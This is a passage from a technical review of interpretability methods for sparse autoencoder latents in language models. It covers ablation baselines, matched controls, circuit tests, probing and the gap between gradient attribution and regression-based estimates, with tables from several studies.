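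Suppose the logit for the right answer is 5.0 with the original activation, 4.2 with the reconstruction, and 4.1 with the reconstruction after the latent is removed. Comparing the first and last values gives a drop of 0.9, but removing the latent caused only 0.1 of it, and reconstruction error caused the other 0.8. The two effects can also have opposite signs and offset each other. A simple check is to run the procedure without changing any latent, because if the output still differs from the baseline, the baseline is wrong.

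Both methods described earlier avoid this problem. One compares the outputs from the reconstruction with and without the latent, $F(\hat{x}-z_jd_j)-F(\hat{x})$, and the other keeps the error term in both runs, $F(x-z_jd_j)-F(x)$. They can give different results because the later layers are nonlinear.

Keeping the error term leaves the model closer to its normal state, so it suits claims about how the model ordinarily behaves. However, the error term may contain some of the same information as the latent, which would make the latent seem less important. Comparing two reconstructions avoids this, but the model may already behave abnormally before the ablation, especially where reconstruction is poor. On the prompts that Li and Subramani used, the SAEs for Gemma-2-2B left 6 per cent of the variance unexplained at the first layer and 53 per cent at layer 22.

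### The replacement value

Replacing a latent's activation with zero, with its mean, or with a value patched in from another prompt tests different things. Zero ablation tests what happens when the latent contributes nothing. Zero is a normal value for most latents, since they are inactive on most tokens. But a latent that is active on every prompt of a task is never zero there, so setting it to zero may push the model into an unfamiliar state.

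Mean ablation removes only the latent's variation around its average. If the latent has nearly the same activation on every prompt, replacing that activation with the mean changes almost nothing, even if the model would fail without the latent. Zero ablation would then show a large effect and mean ablation almost none. Both results would be correct, because zero ablation also removes the average.

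Patching is narrower still. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define the indirect effect of a latent's activation $a$ on a measure $m$ of the output as

$$\mathrm{IE}=m\big(x_{\text{clean}}\mid \mathrm{do}(a=a_{\text{patch}})\big)-m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

Here $a_{\text{patch}}$ is the latent's value on the other prompt, and "do" means that the experimenter sets the value. If the clean prompt is "The teacher" and the other is "The teachers", $m$ could be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". A latent that separates singular from plural nouns can have a large effect in this test. A latent that is equally active on both words must score zero, even if the model's output depends on it, because the swap leaves its value unchanged.

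An easy way to check whether a result depends on the replacement value is to try a second one. Li and Subramani repeated their main experiments with mean ablation instead of zero ablation. The accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and of 0.80 to 0.86 for single neurons. Their main conclusions held, although in some Llama models the neurons' importance depended noticeably on the method. They did not repeat the comparison for SAE latents.

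### Target and off-target effects

An ablation that lowers performance on one task may also lower it on every other task. Li and Subramani tested for this in circuits, which are small sets of model parts that together produce a behaviour. Under one of their two selection methods, ablating a task's own circuit of attention heads and feed-forward blocks lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. If they had tested each circuit only on its own task, the damage would have looked specific to that task.

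Marks and colleagues measured the wanted and unwanted effects of ablating latents in one experiment. They trained a classifier on short biographies to tell professors from nurses. Gender perfectly predicted profession in these biographies, so the classifier could succeed by using either. After training, they ablated latents that a person had judged irrelevant to profession and tested the classifier on balanced data.

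| | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Output matches profession | 61.9% | 88.5% |
| Output matches gender | 87.4% | 54.0% |
| Profession accuracy in the worst group | 24.4% | 76.0% |

Chance is 50 per cent in the first two rows. The profession score rose, so the fall in the gender score does not mean that the ablation broke the classifier.

### Matched controls

Removing any set of active latents may do some harm, so a drop in performance needs to be compared with the drop from removing control latents. The controls should be active about as often and about as strongly as the latents under test. If removing them does similar damage, the test gives no evidence that the chosen latents affect the model more than the controls do.

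*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* turns this comparison into a score. With $A_0$ the accuracy before any ablation, $A_S$ the accuracy after ablating the chosen set and $A_C$ the accuracy after ablating the controls,

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{A_C-A_S}{A_0}.$$

A score of zero means that the chosen set mattered no more than the controls.

The conclusion of *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) depends heavily on controls. The paper studies 26 latents in Llama-3.3-70B associated with self-correction, in which the model breaks off an answer and tries again. Ablating them reduced the rate of self-correction from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, whereas ablating random latents matched for frequency and strength gave a rate of 4.2 per cent. Both ablations had similar effects on the quality of the first attempt, so general damage is unlikely to explain the difference.

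Comparisons between latents should account for strength, because a strongly active latent produces a larger edit. In one SAE, Noël found that the median edit size rose from 3.60 for the rarest tenth of latents to 14.76 for the most frequent tenth. Noël also compared a trained SAE's rarest latents with equally rare ones from a randomised SAE. Measured by KL divergence, the trained latents had about 0.68 times the effect of the randomised ones, but about 1.69 times the effect after Noël divided each effect by the size of the edit. The raw effect measures what a latent contributes at its usual strength, while the effect divided by edit size measures how sensitive the model is to the latent's direction, so a paper should state which it reports.

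Matching controls on frequency and strength may not be enough if the selection method favours latents with large effects. Cho and colleagues selected latents whose decoder directions resembled the vector for a single word, and this resemblance alone might make a latent affect that word's logit. They therefore also compared the chosen latents with controls whose directions were similarly close to word vectors. The chosen latents still had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine combinations of model, SAE and layer.

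### An example with nine latents

Hoang and colleagues followed most of these steps in the experiment introduced earlier, where they ablated nine latents. In their task, Word Content, a prompt might establish that "produce" and "smell" together mean "find", and then give a list containing both words among unrelated ones. Gemma-2-2B has to supply the label, which in this example is "find".

Hoang and colleagues built 50,000 examples from 1,000 sets of assignments and kept only those that the model answered correctly, so accuracy starts at 100 per cent. They then looked for latents active at the last token on at least 90 per cent of all examples and, for at least 90 per cent of the assignment sets, on at least 90 per cent of that set's examples. Nine latents in the TopK SAE qualified. A latent for one trigger word would have failed, because most prompts do not contain that word.

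They set all nine latents to zero at the last token and kept the SAE error term. They also ran 20 control ablations, each removing nine other latents with similar frequency and average strength. Accuracy was 18.4 per cent after the main ablation and averaged 93.6 per cent in the controls, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. The necessity score is therefore (93.6 − 18.4)/100, or about 0.75.

The test was repeated on three other tasks and two other kinds of SAE. One of these was a Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested groups of latents so that each group can reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it. Each table cell gives the accuracy after removing the chosen latents, then the average accuracy for the controls, with the number of latents in brackets.

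| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a word from earlier in the prompt | 95.7 / 98.3 (5) | 65.1 / 95.7 (5) | 64.3 / 95.8 (4) |
| Word Content | 76.5 / 93.4 (25) | 18.4 / 93.6 (9) | 19.9 / 94.7 (14) |
| Completing rules about invented words | 71.3 / 94.4 (78) | 47.1 / 95.7 (22) | 17.9 / 92.1 (20) |
| Translating a word | 89.9 / 98.7 (27) | 72.9 / 98.2 (14) | 66.0 / 97.5 (16) |

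The size of the effect varied greatly between SAEs on the same model and layer. For copying with the ReLU SAE, the difference from the controls was only 2.6 points.

The Word Content result is strong evidence that the nine latents matter together, but one of them might account for most of the effect, or several might duplicate one another. Removing each latent alone would show which are individually necessary. Restoring each one after removing all nine would show whether any is enough by itself.

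The reported accuracies also don't show that the set is specific to Word Content, since they cover only the task each set was selected for. The reported overlap between the TopK sets implies that four of the nine latents were also among the five selected for copying. Hoang and colleagues suggest that latents shared between tasks may support a more general ability to use patterns in the prompt.

### Whether the effect is the same across contexts

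Repeating an ablation in many contexts shows whether the effect is real. In Noël's experiments, five of 93 latents had an effect that disappeared with four times as much text. Repetition also shows whether a latent does the same thing each time, which an average accuracy does not measure.

Hoang and colleagues call their test for a shared direction, introduced earlier, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. Each removal of a latent gives a vector of logit changes, with one entry for every token in the vocabulary:

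$$\Delta_j^{(c)}=\phi_c(\hat{x}-z_jd_j)-\phi_c(\hat{x}).$$

Here $\phi_c$ is the rest of the model in context $c$, up to the logits. The edit is always a multiple of $d_j$, but attention, feed-forward blocks and normalisation in later layers can make its effect on the logits vary with context.

To compare directions, the analysis divides each vector by its length, giving $v_1,\dots,v_n$ for $n$ contexts. It then averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of different contexts:

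$$R_j=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\lt k}v_i\cdot v_k.$$

A score of 1 means that every removal changes the logits in exactly the same direction. Hoang and colleagues call the pattern a directed ray if the score is at least 0.80. If the same angle separated every pair of effects, a score of 0.80 would correspond to an angle of about 37 degrees.

A low score can have several causes. Suppose removing a latent moves the logits in one direction in two contexts and in the opposite direction in two others. Of the six pairs of effects, two have a similarity of 1 and four have a similarity of −1, so the score is (2 − 4)/6, or −0.33. The effects all lie on one line, but steering with the latent would push the logits the wrong way in half of these contexts. The score would also be low, at zero, if the four effects were at right angles to one another.

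Conversely, a high score does not guarantee a reliable effect. Because the formula ignores length, a latent can score 1 even if its effect is a thousand times larger in one context than in the others. The analysis flags such latents separately.

Only three of the 239 selections were directed rays. This total covers the four tasks in the earlier table and all three SAEs, counting a latent once for each task it was selected for. There is little reason to expect a shared direction in such tasks, as the earlier example of copying "apple" or "car" showed.

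A test using facts about cities was more favourable to latents, because Paris is in France whatever the prompt. Here, the researchers used an optimisation method to find latents whose values they could swap between prompts to change the country the model named.

| Outcome | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected latents | 12,900 | 2,828 | 3,654 |
| Too little evidence to test | 5,185 | 1,661 | 1,904 |
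| Eligible latents | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
| One shared direction | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Effects mostly within a few dimensions | 1,078 | 424 | 530 |
| Opposite directions, or several distinct ones | 12 | 11 | 3 |
| Diffuse effects | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| Undefined | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |

Directed rays were most common among eligible TopK latents, but made up only 1.2 per cent of them. Latents whose effects lay within a few dimensions were much more common, at 14 per cent of eligible latents in the ReLU SAE, 36 per cent in the TopK SAE and 30 per cent in the Matryoshka SAE. Removing one of these latents has a structured effect, but no single fixed change to the logits can describe it.

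An undefined latent had enough evidence to be tested but fitted none of the patterns. The analysis skips latents with too little evidence, meaning those with fewer than eight usable contexts or too many removals that had no measurable effect. It tests the rest for a single direction first, followed by opposite directions on one line, several separate directions and a few shared dimensions. It then tries looser versions of these patterns. "Diffuse" has its own criteria, so a latent that fails the other tests is not necessarily diffuse. For example, a latent whose effects agree moderately, with a score of 0.6, could miss the threshold for a shared direction without being scattered enough to count as diffuse.

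Undefined latents are evidence against the idea that effects usually share one direction, because they failed that test, but they don't support the claim that effects are usually diffuse. Of the 239 selections, 159 were undefined and 74 of the other 80 were diffuse, so the finding that diffuse effects dominate applies to only a third of the selections. The counts also come from one layer of one model and depend on thresholds that Hoang and colleagues describe as reporting conventions.

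### Sparse feature circuits

Latents may jointly explain a behaviour even if few of them have a fixed effect on the logits. The best-known early evidence for this comes from work on sparse feature circuits, which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) extended to Gemma-2-2B in the conference version of their paper. Menon and colleagues found latents that tracked a property and then tested their effects, whereas Marks and colleagues started with a behaviour and searched for latents with a large indirect effect on it, using gradients to estimate the effects of many latents at once.

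One experiment was on subject–verb agreement. For instance, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do", although the nearest noun is plural. The experiment used SAEs throughout Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. Each latent and each SAE error term, at each token position, was a possible member of the circuit, or node. The final circuit contained the nodes whose estimated effects exceeded a threshold.

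To test a circuit $C$, they replaced every node outside it with its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived. Their score, called faithfulness, is

$$\text{faithfulness}(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(M)$ is the result for the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ the result with every node at its average. On sentences not used to find the circuits, about 100 nodes accounted for most of the behaviour in Pythia-70M and about 500 did so in Gemma-2-2B. Circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 and 50,000 to account for half.

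That comparison overstates how well the latents do, because some of the nodes are error terms. An error term is a whole vector and can carry far more information than a neuron. When Marks and colleagues excluded the error terms in the residual stream, the circuits performed much worse. They also left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation, because early nodes tend to respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words.

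The reverse experiment, ablating nodes from the circuit, is stronger evidence that the latents themselves affect the model. Ablating only a few nodes eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb, even with every SAE error term left in place. Achieving the same effect by ablating neurons required hundreds of neurons in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma-2-2B.

Marks and colleagues also examined the circuits to see how the models solve the task. Some latents detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, and others promote the matching verb forms. When a clause separates the subject from its verb, latents that detect the clause's boundaries help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. Gemma-2-2B also has latents that track the number of a noun phrase until the phrase ends. This account is plausible, but they based it on smaller circuits of 86 and 223 nodes to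 keep the manual work manageable. Each circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.21, so by their own measure the account covers about a fifth of the behaviour.

### Consistency and specificity of circuits

A circuit built from average effects may not describe what happens on any particular example. Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks, including addition, multiple-choice science questions and indirect object identification, in which the model reads about two people and has to name the one who receives something. For their experiment on SAE latents, they used Gemma-2-2B and kept the error terms fixed, as Marks and colleagues had done.

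For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10% of scored latents with the largest estimated effects on the answer. The task's circuit consisted of the latents that appeared in at least half of these sets. They then calculated the average share of each example's set that the circuit covered, and tested the effect of ablating the circuit on separate examples.

| Unit | Average share of an example's set covered by the task circuit | Extra damage to the circuit's own task |
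|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE latents | 17.3% | 28.3% |
| Attention heads and feed-forward blocks | 91–100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |

The last column compares the effect of ablating a task's own circuit with that of ablating other tasks' circuits, as a percentage of the original accuracy. Latents were therefore fairly specific to a task, but they varied a lot between examples of the same task. When a latent had to appear in three-quarters of the examples, the circuit covered at most 8.4 per cent of an average example's set on any task. SAEs with four times as many latents gave similar results on the three tasks that Li and Subramani tested them on. Much of the latents' lead over neurons came from addition, where coverage was 41 per cent for latents and 4 per cent for neurons.

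The circuits affected behaviour on most tasks. Necessity was between 0.57 and 0.75 for addition, two sets of science questions and a question about the colours of objects. These scores may be somewhat too high, because the control sets matched the circuits in size but not in how often or how strongly their latents were active. Setting a control latent to zero has no effect on examples where it is already inactive. The specificity result is more reliable because it compares one task's circuit with another's. Ablating a task's own circuit removed all of the model's accuracy on addition and 55 to 72 per cent of its accuracy on the other three tasks. Ablating another task's circuit removed 26 to 31 per cent on these four tasks. The latent circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits, averaging 226 latents against 2,242 neurons.

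Indirect object identification gave a very different result. Its circuit contained the 256 latents that recurred most often across examples, and ablating all of them left accuracy at 100 per cent. But ablating each example's own top latents lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. Some of this contrast is expected, because Li and Subramani chose each example's own latents for their estimated effect on that same example. They conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ from one example to the next.

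## What activation statistics reveal about the effect of an intervention

An SAE can have more than a hundred thousand latents, so researchers rarely ablate them all. They usually start with a shortlist of latents whose activations correlate with the model's answers or differ between two kinds of text. This assumes that a latent that tracks a behaviour probably also affects it. Earlier work on probing showed that similar assumptions can fail.

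### The lesson from probing

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that the model's own task plays no part in training the probe, so the probe's accuracy can't show whether the model uses the information. In one experiment that Belinkov reviews, every example in a model's training data had the same value of a property, which made the property useless for the task. A probe could still learn to predict the property from the model's activations.

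In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information from a language model's activations to test whether the model used it. They studied BERT, which predicts words from the context on both sides. They trained a linear probe to detect the information in BERT's final activations, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common class. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

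| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before removal | After removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probe could predict phrase boundaries fairly well, but removing the boundary information did not hurt BERT's predictions when BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the word was hidden, as it usually is in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, slightly more than removing random directions did. BERT may also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which this intervention did not change.

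The removal method could delete far more than the intended property. To remove grammatical relations between words, it deleted 738 directions from activations with only 768 entries. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and found that deleting as many random directions did even more damage for two of three properties. With a more precise method that deleted 41 directions, removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy from 94.1 to 79.5 per cent, while removing random directions hardly changed it. This supports the original conclusion that BERT uses grammatical relations. They did not retest phrase boundaries, but deleting too much would exaggerate an effect, so it can't explain why removing phrase boundaries had none.

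Probes can also miss information that affects a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. Patching the middle-layer activations for the objects changed the predicted count, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately, but patching had no effect.

The same mismatch appears with SAE latents. In a true-or-false task, Tiwari and colleagues ranked latents by how closely each decoder direction aligned with a truth classifier, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each latent. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings. That is well above the 0.6 expected by chance, but the answer was not especially sensitive to the other 88 latents that aligned most closely with the classifier.

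### Attribution and the probe-implied change

Guo and colleagues ask whether activations and outputs recorded on ordinary prompts are enough to determine what an intervention would do. Let $x$ be the activation, $F(x)$ the model's output, and $\Delta(x)$ the edit, meaning the vector that the intervention adds to $x$. They define the attribution of the intervention as

$$\alpha(\Delta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(x)\cdot\nabla F(x)\big],$$

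where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the gradient $\nabla F(x)$ gives the slope of the output in every direction. If an edit moves the activation 2 units in a direction where the slope is 0.3, it contributes 0.6. This is a first-order estimate, so it is accurate for small edits but can fail for large ones, because the slope may change along the way. It is also cheap, since a single backward pass through the model gives the gradient for a prompt, and the same gradient serves for every latent.

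A latent's attribution is specific to the intervention, so the same latent can have a positive attribution for steering at the last token and a negative one for ablation at every token.

Observational methods give no such estimate directly. A correlation ranks latents but does not predict how much the output will change after an edit. To get a prediction, Guo and colleagues use a linear regression. For each prompt they compute a score $q=d_j\cdot x_{\text{last}}$, the inner product of the latent's decoder direction with the activation at the last token. They then regress the output on the score, which gives a slope $\beta$, and define the probe-implied change as

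$$\rho(\Delta)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{change in } q],\qquad \beta=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(q,F)}{\mathrm{var}(q)}.$$

If the output tends to be 0.5 higher on prompts where the score is one unit higher, the regression implies that adding two units will raise the output by 1. For a single score, the correlation with the output is a rescaled version of $\beta$, as is the difference between class averages when the target has two values.

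### Why recorded activations do not determine the effect

If an activation has two entries that are equal on every recorded prompt, two different models could produce the same data.

| Activation | Output of model A, $F=x_1$ | Output of model B, $F=x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| (3, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| (3, 2), after adding 1 to $x_1$ in (2, 2) | 3 | 2 |

A latent that represents $x_1$ correlates perfectly with the output in both models. Steering with it raises A's output by 1 and leaves B's unchanged. A third model with $F=2x_2-x_1$ would also fit the recorded data, but the same edit would lower its output by 1. No calculation on the first three rows can determine which model produced them, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal on every prompt in those rows.

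The general argument works the same way. Take all the differences between recorded activations and let $V$ be the space they span. In the example, $V$ is the diagonal line. Choose a vector $\zeta$ at right angles to $V$ and a recorded activation $x_0$, and define a new response function

$$F_\zeta(x)=F(x)+\zeta\cdot(x-x_0).$$

The extra term is zero on every recorded activation, so $F_\zeta$ and $F$ give identical data. But the attribution and the true average effect of the full edit both change by $\zeta$ times the average edit. If the average edit lies even partly outside $V$, a suitable $\zeta$ can give the attribution any value.

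The proof assumes that the edit is added to the activation, with the SAE error term kept and the rest of the model fixed. It also assumes that the recorded target comes from the model's own output, possibly with noise that averages to zero, and that the output is a smooth function of the activation. The most important assumption is that $F_\zeta$ counts as a possible model. If we already knew that the output depended only on $x_1$, we could rule out B in the example, and the data would then determine the edit's effect. Limiting how sharply the slope can change would not help, because the added term has a constant slope.

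Gradients avoid the problem because they are computed from the model itself, whereas the proof covers only what can be inferred from recorded activations and outputs. The gradient is (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, even at an activation where their outputs are equal. The dot product of each gradient with the edit (1, 0) gives the correct effect, which is 1 for A and 0 for B.

In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, the condition on the edit nearly always held. They compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length, and no group used to measure effects had more than eleven prompts. The recorded differences in a group therefore spanned at most ten dimensions, and a typical steering edit lay more than 99.9 per cent outside them. That figure is so high mostly because the groups were small. With enough varied prompts, the activations might span the whole space, and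 the proof would no longer apply. Researchers could then in principle work out the slopes from the data, but a correlation or a straight-line fit could still get them wrong.

The effect of an edit also isn't enough to determine what the latent does on ordinary text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many kinds of intervention move activations outside their natural distribution. This can be harmless or seriously misleading, depending on how the network behaves outside that distribution. Model A responds to $x_1$ alone, but if $x_1$ and $x_2$ never differ on real text, that response has no separate role in the model's normal behaviour.

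### Three reasons for the gap

Once the gradients are known, Guo and colleagues can split the gap between the two predictions exactly:

$$\rho-\alpha=\text{curvature term}+\text{omitted-variable term}-\text{edit–gradient covariance}.$$

In their small example, each term accounts for the whole gap. The table's last column adds the true average change, calculated from the same functions.

| Source of the gap | Activations | Output | Edit | Probe-implied change | Attribution | True change |
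|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | −1 or 1, equally often | $x^3$ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | $x_1=x_2$ | $x_2$ | add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit–gradient covariance | 0 or 2, equally often | $x^2/4$ | set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The curvature term, called the Stein residual, arises when the output is not a straight-line function of the activation. The regression measures how the output differs between prompts, whereas the effect of a small edit depends on the slope at each prompt. For example, the curve $x^3$ passes through (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The line through those points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both.

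An omitted variable is one that rises and falls with the latent's score but that the edit doesn't change. In the table, as in model B, the output depends on $x_2$, but the regression assigns the effect to $x_1$ because the two always move together. In a language model, the omitted variable may be another latent or the same latent at another token. When Guo and colleagues added scores from other tokens to the regression, the coefficient for the last token changed sign for 108 of 361 latent–task pairs. The attribution, unlike the coefficient, doesn't depend on which other scores the analyst includes.

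The covariance term matters when the size of the edit varies with the model's sensitivity. Zero ablation makes no change where a latent is off and a large change where it is strongly active. In the last row of the table, the output is also most sensitive where the activation is high. Multiplying the average edit, −1, by the average slope, 0.5, gives −0.5, which is only half of the attribution. Steering adds the same vector on every prompt, so it has no covariance term. For zero ablation, the covariance was larger than the product of the averages for 17 to 52 per cent of pairs, depending on the model. This is unsurprising because a latent that is off on most prompts has edits of very uneven size.

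The last row also shows that attribution can be less accurate than regression for a full-sized ablation. The regression gives the true average change of −0.5, while the attribution is twice as large. The ablation moves the activation from one recorded value, 2, to another, 0, and the regression line passes through both, whereas the gradient describes only the slope at the starting point.

### The experiment on four models

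Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with one SAE at one layer. Their eleven tasks covered facts about countries and people, antonyms, last letters of words, patterns set up in the prompt, and arithmetic. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and another 1,755 to measure effects on the log-probability of the right answer, expressed in standard deviations for the task.

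The study compared prompts within small groups because a regression on a whole task would mostly measure differences between answers and between prompt lengths. It selected latents using FDFI, a test of feature importance that allows for dependence between latents. This gave 756 latent–task pairs with usable estimates, only 23 of them from Llama.

For steering by one unit, the attribution was typically only 2.8 to 4.6 per cent as large as the change the regression implied. Regression slopes from small groups are noisy, and noise alone could make a slope look much larger than the attribution. To test this, Guo and colleagues ran 20,000 simulations for each model, assuming that the two were truly equal. The typical ratio was higher than the observed one in every simulation, so the overall gap is very unlikely to be noise. The evidence is weaker for individual pairs, as only 227 of the 756 had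 a statistically significant gap.

They then steered with 380 latents chosen for their large regression slopes. The attribution was closer than the slope to the measured effect in every case, and typically matched it to within about 0.1 per cent. The close match is unsurprising, because any smooth function follows its gradient over a small enough step, and these steps typically changed the probability of the answer by less than a tenth of a per cent. The more informative finding is that the regression slopes were typically 130 to 400 times too large.

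Single-latent ablations are a harder test because the experimenter doesn't choose the size of the edit. Guo and colleagues zeroed one latent at a time, at every token except the first.

| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablations, counting each prompt separately | 1,795 | 10,727 | 29,180 | 1,782 |
| Right sign, gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Right sign, probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
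| Mean absolute error, gradient | 0.026 | 0.097 | 0.082 | 0.009 |
| Mean absolute error, probe | 0.329 | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.308 |
| Correlation with the true effect, gradient | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Correlation with the true effect, probe | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.42 |

The gradient predictions were clearly better on every measure, but on the Gemma models they were much more accurate about the direction of an effect than about its size.

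The probe's scores for sign are worse than chance, but they exclude ablations with no effect and count a prediction of zero as wrong, so they don't show that the probe usually predicted the opposite effect. The regression uses only the last token, so it predicts zero whenever the latent is inactive there. Of the 548 pairs with a non-negligible attribution for ablation, 213 involved a latent that was never active at the last token. Part of the probe's failure therefore comes from using only the last token rather than from using correlations.

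Guo and colleagues checked this with regressions on scores averaged over the whole prompt. Including more tokens reduced the share of pairs with a predicted change of zero to at most 2 per cent, but the predictions were still unreliable. They still overstated the attribution severalfold and had the opposite sign for 16 to 54 per cent of pairs.

The gradient also explains the earlier "Turkish" example from Gemma-2-9B. Zeroing the latent that FDFI ranked first moved the activation by 97 units, but the gradient predicted that the output would change by only 0.012 standard deviations, and it changed by 0.015. Zeroing the latent ranked 23rd moved the activation by only 24 units, but the gradient predicted an output change of 0.224 standard deviations, and the true change was 0.201. The edit to the top-ranked latent was large, but the output was almost insensitive to changes in that direction,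 which no measure of the latent's activity could have shown.

### Choosing latents by attribution

A better estimate of effects should also help in choosing latents. To test this, Guo and colleagues used several methods to pick sets of up to ten latents for each task, then zeroed each set on prompts not used to compute the attributions. They measured the absolute change in the answer's average log-probability. The table compares attribution with each alternative over 28 combinations of model and task.

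| Alternative method | Average advantage of attribution, in standard deviations | Combinations where attribution had the larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the output | 0.95 | 28 of 28 |
| Rank test | 0.93 | 28 of 28 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.72 | 24 of 28 |
| Regression slope | 1.06 | 28 of 28 |
| FDFI | 0.49 | 23 of 28 |

The advantage over FDFI is uncertain, since its 95 per cent interval runs from −0.18 to 1.44 and the FDFI sets had the larger average effect on Gemma-2-2B. The comparison also favours attribution by design, because attribution selects latents whose predicted effects add up in the same direction, and the experiment measures the size of the combined effect. A researcher trying to correct one mistake may prefer a smaller, more specific change to a large effect on the right answer's probability.

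A latent can have a large gradient and still be inactive on nearly every prompt, in which case zeroing it does almost nothing. Tiwari and colleagues ranked latents by gradient alone, and removing the top 16 flipped only 5.4 per cent of the model's answers, about the same as removing the 16 latents best aligned with their truth classifier. This result is weak evidence against attribution, which multiplies the gradient by the edit and so gives rarely active latents a score near zero. GradSAE, which Shu and colleagues used to estimate a latent's influence, also combines activations with gradients.

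Tiwari and colleagues compared sets of 16 latents. The most effective set contained the latents whose activations and decoder directions together best reproduced the classifier's output, and choosing them required no gradients. Removing these latents flipped 17.6 per cent of answers, compared with 18.1 per cent for removing the classifier's entire direction. Activation statistics can therefore find causally relevant latents if the search starts from a direction that already affects the model's output, but Tiwari and colleagues had to ablate the direction to learn that it did.

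### Where first-order estimates fail

The example with $F=x^2/4$ shows why an attribution can be wrong. Zeroing an activation of 2 lowers the output by 1, but the slope at the starting point predicts a fall of 2. For a general edit $\delta$, the change in the output is

$$F(x+\delta)-F(x)=\nabla F(x)\cdot\delta+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+\dots,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. The second-order term in the example is +1, and adding it to −2 gives the correct answer.

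In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) used this term to correct first-order estimates of patching effects, mostly for attention heads and neurons. Their correction can treat the edit as one step or split it into several, recomputing the slope and curvature at each step. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

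| Model and task | First-order estimate | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

On the factual tasks, the errors were still large after five steps. On Pythia-410M, the edits were so large that a single correction overshot and made the estimates worse.

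Most of the error came from the layers after the edited component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so inspecting a component in isolation doesn't reveal whether its estimate is reliable. Zhang and Wang divide the second-order term by the first-order estimate and treat a high ratio as a warning. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the estimates it flagged were off by that much. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) instead patches a few components exactly and uses the measured errors to correct the rest, because a few components account for most of the error and each component's error is similar across prompts of the same task.

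The accuracy of first-order estimates also depends on what the experimenter edits. Marks and colleagues found that the estimates were generally good for SAE latents, though sometimes too small. Averaging gradients from several points between the latent's old and new values improved them. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports much less accurate estimates for connections between model components, where they accounted for only 27 per cent of the variance in true effects.

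Stronger steering also made the attribution less accurate. Guo and colleagues added up to five times each latent's largest observed activation. When they added an amount equal to that activation, the attribution was off by more than half for 4 to 24 per cent of the pairs selected by FDFI. When they added five times as much, this rose to 65 to 74 per cent. The attribution became less useful for ranking as well. Among the latents selected for a task, it identified the one with the largest response per unit of steering in 16 of 28 cases at the lower strength and 5 at the higher, compared with about 3 expected by chance.

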